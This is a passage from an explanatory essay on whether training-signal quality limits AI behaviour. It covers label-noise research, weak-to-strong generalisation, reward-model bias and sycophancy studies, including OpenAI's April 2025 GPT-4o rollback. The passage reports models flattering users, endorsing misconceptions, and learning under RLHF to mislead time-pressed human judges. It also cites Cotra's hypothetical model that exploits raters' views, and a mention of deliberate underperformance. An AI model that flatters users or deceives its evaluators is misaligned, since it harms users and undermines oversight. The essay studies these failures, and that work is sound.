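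Human comparisons between two answers fall under the stricter limit. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They showed that when some proportion of the comparisons is flipped at random, the trained model can still rank new pairs almost perfectly at flip rates approaching one half, as long as the data are plentiful and the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart. At exactly one half, it does no better than chance. They also considered raters who are less reliable on close calls, but assumed that these raters are always more likely to pick the better answer than the worse one.

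Random flips weaken the signal. Flipping a quarter of the choices at random cuts a 70 per cent majority for answer A to 60 per cent, and A's lead in the reward model's scores from 0.85 to 0.41. The reward model still ranks A first, but its scores pull the policy away from its prior less strongly.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured this effect by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping about 16 per cent of the pairs halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for one model, while a larger model needed about 33 per cent. The proportion of pairs the models ranked correctly changed much less. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information about which answer was better, but the scores still rose with the length of the answer,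 with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.16 on the original data. When random error hides the raters' preferences, the network's own biases can determine the scores instead, and a policy trained on those scores would probably learn to write needlessly long answers.

### People make predictable mistakes

Human raters' mistakes aren't random. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared artificial errors with real ones in a collection of 1,827 tweets. Experts had labelled every word with its part of speech, and non-experts had later labelled the same words. The researchers replaced up to 20 per cent of the expert labels, using random errors in some runs and the non-experts' mistakes in others, and trained a language model on each version.

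As the number of errors grew, the model's agreement with the experts stayed high if the errors were random, or if they depended only on the correct label, much like the lopsided noise in the digit experiment. But agreement fell steadily with the more systematic human errors, such as those on which most non-experts agreed. Chong and colleagues explain that human errors are correlated with the text, so a model can learn the features that produce them.

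When Chong and colleagues tested the model on labels that contained the same kind of human error, its measured accuracy rose as its true accuracy fell. A developer who judged the model only by the non-experts' labels would have concluded that training was going well. The final row of the table shows an extreme case of this pattern, in which the model gives ten wrong answers and the evaluator gives it a perfect score.

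More data of the same kind would not help, because a larger sample only makes a consistent mistake easier to learn. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues on these grounds that reward models probably absorb any bias that pushes raters working under the same conditions in the same direction, but it does not measure this. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated raters whose mistakes were linked to an irrelevant feature of the answers. In some simulations, training recovered the true preference just as well as with random mistakes. The harm depends on both how often raters err and how the irrelevant feature is distributed, so a link between mistakes and a visible feature is a warning sign rather than proof that a model will learn the wrong preference.

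Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of danger from advanced AI, argues that human feedback cannot align a very capable system, partly because raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A system that learns to predict human ratings faithfully must learn those errors too, so it learns an inaccurate description of what people want. Yudkowsky concludes that if the system then maximises the predicted ratings perfectly, it will kill the people who gave them.

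The tweet experiment supports the first half of this argument, that training copies an evaluator's mistakes. But Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that those mistakes include giving a catastrophe a high rating, and that the system find and pursue such cases. The research on label noise gives no indication of how often that would happen.

Recruiting a wide variety of raters might cancel out some of their errors, but Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, doubts it would cancel out all of them. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to her essay on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover, she imagines a highly capable model called Alex that learns from human ratings and automatic rewards. If Alex doesn't know whether a liberal or a conservative will rate its answer, the two groups' biases might push it toward plain honesty. Cotra accepts that this uncertainty would often make Alex less manipulative.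 But she thinks Alex would pick up cues about who was rating it, and that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

A mixed group of raters makes their errors harder to predict, but cues about who is rating reduce this effect. Suppose Alex gains one point for pandering to a rater's politics when it guesses the rater's side correctly and loses two when it guesses wrong. Pandering then raises its expected score only if it guesses right more than two-thirds of the time. Diversity therefore protects against this sort of bias as long as Alex is bad at guessing raters' views, but it doesn't protect against a bias that all the raters share.

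Cotra also considers a chain of better-informed raters. Alex might talk to third-graders while sixth-graders rate its honesty, then talk to sixth-graders while ninth-graders rate it, and so on. This should teach Alex not to exploit the ignorance of the people it talks to. However, the chain has to end with the best raters the developers can find, and Alex could behave as if those raters were always watching. She compares this to a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. Even if the Church had used only its most brilliant scholars as raters, complete honesty would not always have earned the highest rating.

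### Why would a small bias do great harm?

The most direct challenge to this reasoning comes from Simplicia, the optimist in Zack Davis's series of fictional debates about AI risk. She knows about the digit experiment and asks why biased human ratings would cause death rather than a similarly small loss of performance.

Davis's pessimist, Doomimir, never quite answers Simplicia. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to answer on Doomimir's behalf. He argued that a model doesn't need to be brilliant to work out that a rater can be fooled, since people work this out easily. He added that it can learn to predict one kind of error at a time, long before it has a full picture of the rater. Simplicia had asked why GPT-4 never threatened or bribed its raters if it was clever enough to think of it. Wentworth replied that empty threats and promises don't work very well. He recalled a Boy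 Scout exercise where each participant had to talk a partner into opening a clenched fist. As he remembers it, only two succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and the other, Wentworth, tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over.

A simpler answer to Simplicia is that searching for high scores turns a small average error into a large one. An image classifier that is wrong about 1 per cent of pictures makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time because somebody else chooses the pictures, but a policy chooses its own answers. Suppose a reward model judges 99 per cent of answers correctly but overrates the remaining 1 per cent so badly that they outscore everything else. A policy that writes 100 independent answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose an overrated answer 63 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.99^100 is 0.63.

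How much this matters depends on what the overrated answers are like. If they are just long-winded, the loss is small even if the policy produces them every time. Simplicia's question therefore has no general answer, and we can't answer it from how accurately the raters or the reward model judge a typical answer.

Another reader of the dialogue objected that 90 per cent accuracy is far too low for a powerful system that people will use enormously often. If each of 1,000 decisions independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are is only 37 per cent. Someone else replied that the errors wouldn't be independent, because a reflective system would notice a decision that was very different from its usual ones. That is a fair correction, but it helps only with isolated lapses, because if a system had consistently learned the wrong thing from its raters,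 its wrong decisions would resemble its usual ones.

### Can a strong model learn from a weak one?

In the digit experiment, most labels were wrong, but the errors were artificial. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2023) came closer to the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. It replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and tested whether a much larger model could learn from the small model's labels without inheriting its limitations.

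For each task, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this the ceiling, and measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

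If the supervisor is 60 per cent accurate, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student reaches 75 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap, a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, the research group where Belrose worked, noted in a write-up of the same method that a student would also have a PGR of zero if it imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its flaws.

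The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every combination, but the size of the gain varied widely.

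| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
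| ChatGPT comparisons | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, without the raters' choices |

These results contradict the ceiling claim, at least as a general rule. The student beat its supervisor even though its only information about the task came from the supervisor's labels and its own pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already knew how to do the task, so the labels only had to indicate which of its abilities to use.

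The confidence method fits this explanation. It adds a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. Much of the gap between the student and its ceiling therefore came from the pressure to agree with its supervisor.

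Students did worst on ChatGPT comparisons, the task most relevant to RLHF. They recovered only about 30 to 40 per cent of the gap, even after the extra training on the text of the answers and with training stopped at the ideal moment. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Pretraining might also have made the students' task artificially easy, because their training text probably contained human answers to similar questions. To test this, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise newer image models pretrained without category labels. AlexNet was 56.6 per cent accurate, and its best student reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9. So a student can improve on its supervisor without pretraining on human answers, though here it closed less than half the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling.

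### How many mistakes did the students copy?

Alex Turner cited both the digit experiment and the OpenAI results in an online argument about Yudkowsky's claim. He pointed out that stronger students kept doing better with the same supervisor. He argued that labelling mistakes will certainly cause some problems, but that the evidence doesn't support treating them as an obvious route to disaster.

Wentworth thought that the digit experiment, if it was relevant at all, supported Yudkowsky. The correct label had always been at least as common as any wrong one. He read the graph as showing that accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the correct label and a wrong one were equally common, and he expected it to fall to nearly zero once the wrong label became more common. Human raters are dangerous in the cases where their most likely answer is wrong. Turner replied that an error affecting a large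 minority of labels is also regular and easy to describe, so if Yudkowsky were right, it should have done noticeable damage.

Wentworth's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. A regular error only changes a model's most probable answer if it becomes the most common label among cases that the model can recognise. One objection in the thread was that accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fell steadily with added noise even though the correct label was always the most common. The digit experiments suggest that this happened because the network had too little data to average out the noise. Accuracy in those experiments recovered when the network had enough data, and didn't fall at all when Rolnick and colleagues calculated the average gradient exactly.

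Wentworth also used the OpenAI graphs to estimate how many of a typical student's mistakes came from copying. He took the supervisor to be right on 60 per cent of language questions. When the supervisor was right, the student agreed about 90 per cent of the time, so it made its own mistakes on about 6 per cent of all questions. When the supervisor was wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer about 70 per cent of the time, which is 28 per cent of all questions. The student was therefore wrong on about 34 per cent of questions, and Wentworth attributed more than four-fifths of those mistakes to copying.

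Another participant pointed out that this estimate wrongly assumes the student would have answered every one of those questions correctly if it had been trained on perfect labels. Two models with similar architecture and training are likely to get many of the same hard questions wrong. A student the same size as its supervisor makes most of the same mistakes even when it hasn't learned them from the supervisor's labels. Measuring how many errors came from the weak labels requires comparing the student with a copy trained on correct answers.

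The PGR allows a rough version of that comparison. In Wentworth's figures, the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the student 66, so the student is wrong on 34 per cent of questions. If the student had recovered a quarter of the gap, about the median for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it would score 84 per cent with perfect labels. The weak labels would then account for 18 of those 34 points, about half of its mistakes. If it had recovered half the gap, it would score 72 per cent with perfect labels, and the weak labels would account for only 6 points. These figures are approximate and read from graphs of different tasks, but in both cases the weak labels' share of the mistakes is well below four-fifths.

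The same flaw weakens Turner's side of the argument. He emphasised that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. They may have been better at ignoring bad labels, but larger models would also have made fewer of those mistakes if they had trained on perfect labels. Overall agreement between student and supervisor doesn't show whether the student copied a mistake or made it independently because the question was hard for both.

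### What happens when the errors are easy to predict?

An appendix to the OpenAI paper separates them much better because it varies how predictable the errors are while keeping their number fixed. The participant who corrected Wentworth's estimate thought this appendix was the strongest reason to doubt that the main results would carry over to human supervisors.

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues extracted a long list of numerical features from a language model as it read science questions. They trained supervisors that could use only the first part of the list and students that could use all of it. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The students barely improved on their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, which shows that the students had learned the errors.

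Burns and colleagues then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisors'. Students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The students reached about the original supervisor's accuracy but no higher, because they had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

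In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to every question and then asking what the model thought. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The confidence method, which had recovered around 80 per cent of the gap on the original tasks, now recovered about 5 per cent.

These situations are contrived, because real supervisors don't attach their opinion to every question. But Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments may be unrealistic in the opposite direction, by making the supervisor's mistakes too hard to copy. The large models had not learned to predict the mistakes of small models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and may therefore copy a person's mistakes much more easily.

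The length of training matters too. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to match its supervisor's labels should eventually imitate it perfectly. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on language questions by about 15 percentage points over its final value, but they could find the peak only by checking against correct answers.

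### How much of a teacher's error can a student remove?

Theorists have since worked out why a student can outperform its teacher, and when it stops doing so. For example, suppose the true value of something is 9, and a teacher's answer is either 7 or 13, with equal probability, depending on chance events in its training. The teacher's average answer is 10, and its average squared error is (4 + 16)/2, or 10. A student that always answers 10 has a squared error of 1. The improvement of 9 equals the average squared difference between the student's answer and the teacher's.

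*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows in a more general setting that the student's advantage over its teacher depends on how much it disagrees with that teacher. The paper also finds that the student is more likely to gain an advantage when it comes close to the average of the teachers that the same training might have produced. In the example, averaging removes the accidental errors but leaves the student at 10 instead of 9. The remaining error is systematic, so the student cannot detect it from the teacher's answers.

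The student can improve greatly on the teacher when most of the teacher's error is accidental. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in simple two-layer networks, under some conditions, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions, the student gains nothing.

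A teacher may also be unable to represent part of the right answer. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) studies linear models in which a student filters out much of its teacher's random variation but copies what the teacher has learned. The student hits a ceiling on whatever the teacher's structure cannot represent, because fitting the labels forces it to discard information it could have learned. This is the closest thing to a proof of the ceiling claim, but it applies only to that part of the task. A student with useful knowledge from pretraining and a reason not to fit the labels too closely could still get past the ceiling, as the students with the confidence method apparently did.

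In several of these theories, more training on the teacher's labels can harm the student. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that with abundant data, a student corrects its teacher's labels early on but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the strong model for too long, and finds that its performance depends heavily on the quality of the weak one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student can outperform a teacher of exactly the same kind, but only with an intermediate number of labelled examples. It cites a 2025 study of real language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which the student's advantage eventually disappeared as the number of examples from the teacher grew, even when the student was much more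 capable than the teacher.

One participant in the online argument thought that developers could usually prevent a decline in performance by stopping training early, provided that they rewarded the model's individual steps and the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. He still expected performance to level off, because training would have to stop sooner for stronger models. He was less confident about training that rewards only outcomes, where a more capable model might find that exploiting a flaw in the task works better.

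Another approach is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, trains the student only on those, and then uses the student to train a stronger model. The paper describes the result as nearly lossless. If that holds up more widely, it would be a considerable improvement on ordinary weak-to-strong training. But a filter that identifies correct labels uses information about correctness that the labels alone don't contain, so its success would show the value of a better training signal.

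The quality of the training signal does not set a general limit on the quality of the trained model. Models regularly outperform their evaluators, both because training averages out random errors and because models draw on what they learned in pretraining. Training does copy an evaluator's mistakes when the model can distinguish the cases where the evaluator errs, the wrong answer is the evaluator's usual one in those cases, and training continues long enough for the model to learn the pattern. The model then moves toward the answers the evaluator would give without random errors. Those answers may be considerably better than any single rater's, but they are still wrong wherever the raters share a mistake.

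More capable models should be better at recognising where people go wrong, which could lead them to copy those mistakes, but they also have more knowledge of their own to correct for a bad label. It is not yet clear which effect will be stronger when the evaluators are human. Burns and colleagues suggested testing this directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models.

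## What does sycophancy show about the limits of training?

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Models copy people's mistakes most easily when the mistakes are predictable, and people's liking for agreement is very predictable. A sycophantic model may have learned the habit from raters who rewarded it, but the habit could also have other causes.

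One way to tell them apart is to compare the training scores of a bad answer from the trained model and a better answer to the same request. If the bad answer scored at least as high, the evaluator was at fault.

If the better answer scored higher, the evaluator was right and something else went wrong. Optimisation may have been incomplete, because training stopped too early or the model never produced the better answer. Or the model may have generalised badly, behaving well on the requests the evaluator scored but not on others. Both problems could arise with a perfect evaluator, so neither supports the claim that control is only as good as the training signal.

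The test requires the training scores, which companies rarely publish, and a reliable judgement of which answer was better. RLHF requires applying the test twice, to the human ratings and to the reward model's scores, because a reward model can misjudge answers that the human raters would have judged correctly.

### How often did evaluators prefer the agreeable answer?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had access to some of these scores because most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they first tested five assistants of the time. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

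They then looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But the bias was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

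Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on several replies to each of 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45 per cent of the time. These comparisons were demanding because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

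Another experiment separates the evaluator's errors from incomplete optimisation. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal evaluator that always preferred the truth still chose one about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because none of the replies corrected the user. So roughly 50 of the 75 percentage points came from the evaluator's errors, and the other 25 from a lack of good replies.

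Optimising against ordinary reward models had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds that Sharma and colleagues measured. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. A reward model scores many qualities at once, so optimising for its score can increase one kind of sycophancy while reducing another.

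More recent data make the raters look somewhat better. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly answers from three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. They also judged whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries to capture a variety of values.

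Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement therefore depends considerably on who rates the answers and what they are asked to do.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right can also train it to agree with users who are wrong. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups can only learn the average preference across all users, which favours agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, although they did not train any models on the comparisons.

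### How does training amplify a weak preference?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training toward the KL-regularised optimum will make a model agree more often with false beliefs. For a user who holds a false belief, let p be the proportion of the starting model's answers that endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of the reweighting factor exp(R/β) over those answers, m₀ the average over the rest, and Z the average over all of them. Training then changes the proportion of endorsements by

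p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Sycophancy rises if m₁ is greater than m₀. When β is large, optimisation is weak, and this condition amounts to endorsements having a higher average reward than corrections. When optimisation is stronger, a few exceptionally high scores can matter more than the average.

For example, suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine-tenths of endorsements score 0 and the other tenth, which are unusually charming, score 3. Endorsements then average 0.3. If the starting model endorses the belief half the time, training with β = 10 lowers that to 49.6 per cent, but training with β = 1 raises it to 64 per cent. A developer who saw sycophancy fall after a little optimisation could be wrong to expect further optimisation to keep reducing it.

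In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so developers can measure it only if they already know which beliefs are false.

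AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that AI judges seemed likely to confuse with agreement. They asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for each value. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also wrote opposite instructions for each value, and used an AI judge to train a small Llama model on each set.

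After 1,000 updates, the models trained to display these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test messages, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew with training, from 0.3 points after ten updates to 1.7 after 500, and by the end the models trained to display a value were more sycophantic than those trained on its opposite for all 20 values. Instructions for randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. This is a clear case of a wrong evaluator, though the effect is modest. A model trained with a neutral judge also agreed inappropriately 37.9 per cent of the time, so most of the sycophancy had some other source.

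### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Training on human approval may make mistakes harder to detect, which would be a more serious problem than flattery, since flattery is fairly easy to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human judges under time pressure.

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and judges with Python experience had ten minutes to check it, including time to run their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model on two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's assessments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests,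 because judges mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, assessments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

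True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward model based on assessments of arguments, the judges did worse than chance. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests judges thought to write. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model misled judges far less.

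The result is widely cited as a natural example of RLHF going wrong, but the experiment had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of questions were unanswerable. The reward models saw no passage. The policy could rarely find the right answer and the evaluator could not recognise it, so training could only optimise how persuasive the argument was.

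Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retest the other two cases. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts to the programming problems explained most of the effect there.

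Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that cutting text short is common in popular training software. They say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. Simulating that limit is reasonable, but the paper did not mention it, and a company would be unlikely to train a model on questions it could not answer.

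The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but not the case that the training signal matters. The same reinforcement learning procedure taught a model to answer correctly when the model and its evaluator could both see the passage, but not when neither could. Because the model and the evaluator gained access to the passage together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the better-informed evaluator.

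### What happened to GPT-4o?

The best-known case of sycophancy followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI published two explanations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

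A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 above a pleasing one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the pleasing answer by 0.5. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.14. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the pleasing answer leads by 0.02, even though both signals' scores are the same as before.

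Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and gave the new version to a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

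The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

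If OpenAI's account is right, the evaluator failed, because pleasing answers got the higher combined reward. OpenAI called this account an early assessment and did not publish the scores, so outsiders cannot check it. The company did not intend the result, since the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the rewards shaped the update, and users in the trial liked it for much the same reason that the thumbs-up signal had favoured it.

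### How sycophantic are newer models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages from invented users, written to tempt the models into agreeing when they shouldn't. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. On average it was 34.2 per cent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it. Because the messages were designed to be difficult, these rates don't show how often the models flatter people in everyday use.

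Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message also raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The models' parameters were the same in all these conditions, so a model that seems honest with strangers may be less honest with people it has information about.

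Sycophancy can affect people in ways that a thumbs-up doesn't capture. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic models misled novices trying to solve problems, made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. Other research it cites found that these models made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the AI. The paper also mentions lawsuits against OpenAI over cases that include a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. Users who have become overconfident will probably still rate the conversation highly, so their feedback can reward the behaviour that harmed them.

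### Does sycophancy come from pretraining?

Yang and colleagues dispute the usual explanation that human preferences cause sycophancy. They tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it adopts the user's opinions, and how often it tries to protect the user's self-image when giving advice. The table averages their results over the three models.

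| Type of sycophancy | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Adopting the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the final sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for text that activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy in each model. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, though they note that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the behaviour.

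Other researchers disagree about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues that found sycophancy in pretrained models, and a later attempt by the blogger nostalgebraist that did not find it in OpenAI's pretrained models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models rarely give up a correct answer when the user merely challenges it, but start to do so after later training. Yang and colleagues used more forceful objections, some with citations. This may explain why their pretrained models conceded so often, since people in ordinary text often concede when shown a citation.

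The measures are also debatable. The benchmark on self-image counts emotional validation and indirect advice as sycophantic, but these are sometimes the right response to a person in distress.

Yang and colleagues make a good case that preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. But this doesn't rule out the training signal as a cause, because the sample answers used in supervised fine-tuning are also a training signal. Protection of the user's self-image rose from 47 to 78 per cent when developers trained the models on answers they had selected. As Yang and colleagues say, this shifts responsibility from the preferences of users and raters toward the developers' choice of data.

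Preference training could also have removed sycophancy, but mostly did not. Sharma and colleagues argue that if the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, training should have removed it from Claude 2. Yang and colleagues did not report the scores for the open models, so it is unclear whether the evaluator failed to penalise sycophancy or the training was too light.

One result looks more like bad generalisation. One of the models, OLMo 3, adopted the user's opinion 82 per cent of the time after preference training and 94 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Such a checker presumably does not assess views on politics or philosophy. If so, the increase was a side effect that a more accurate checker would not have prevented.

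Pretraining is also a poor explanation for GPT-4o's sudden change. Users saw a clear difference between one version and the next, and OpenAI says its updates to the model involve new post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

### Did control work in the end?

Supporters of the white-box argument can take encouragement from these results. A better training signal reduced sycophancy that a bad one had caused. An ideal evaluator cut sycophantic replies to the hardest misconceptions from 75 to 25 per cent, and training on correctness made Wen and colleagues' models more accurate and less misleading. At least one recent model almost never agreed inappropriately on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. OpenAI began restoring the old model four days after the rollout started, which it could do because it had an exact copy of the earlier parameters.

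This reading is fair, and it counts against the view that training on human feedback must produce models that flatter. Developers can measure sycophancy and reduce it. The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence for gradient-based control in particular, because the immediate remedies were a new instruction and a return to an earlier set of parameters, neither of which required gradient descent to remove the habit from the faulty model.

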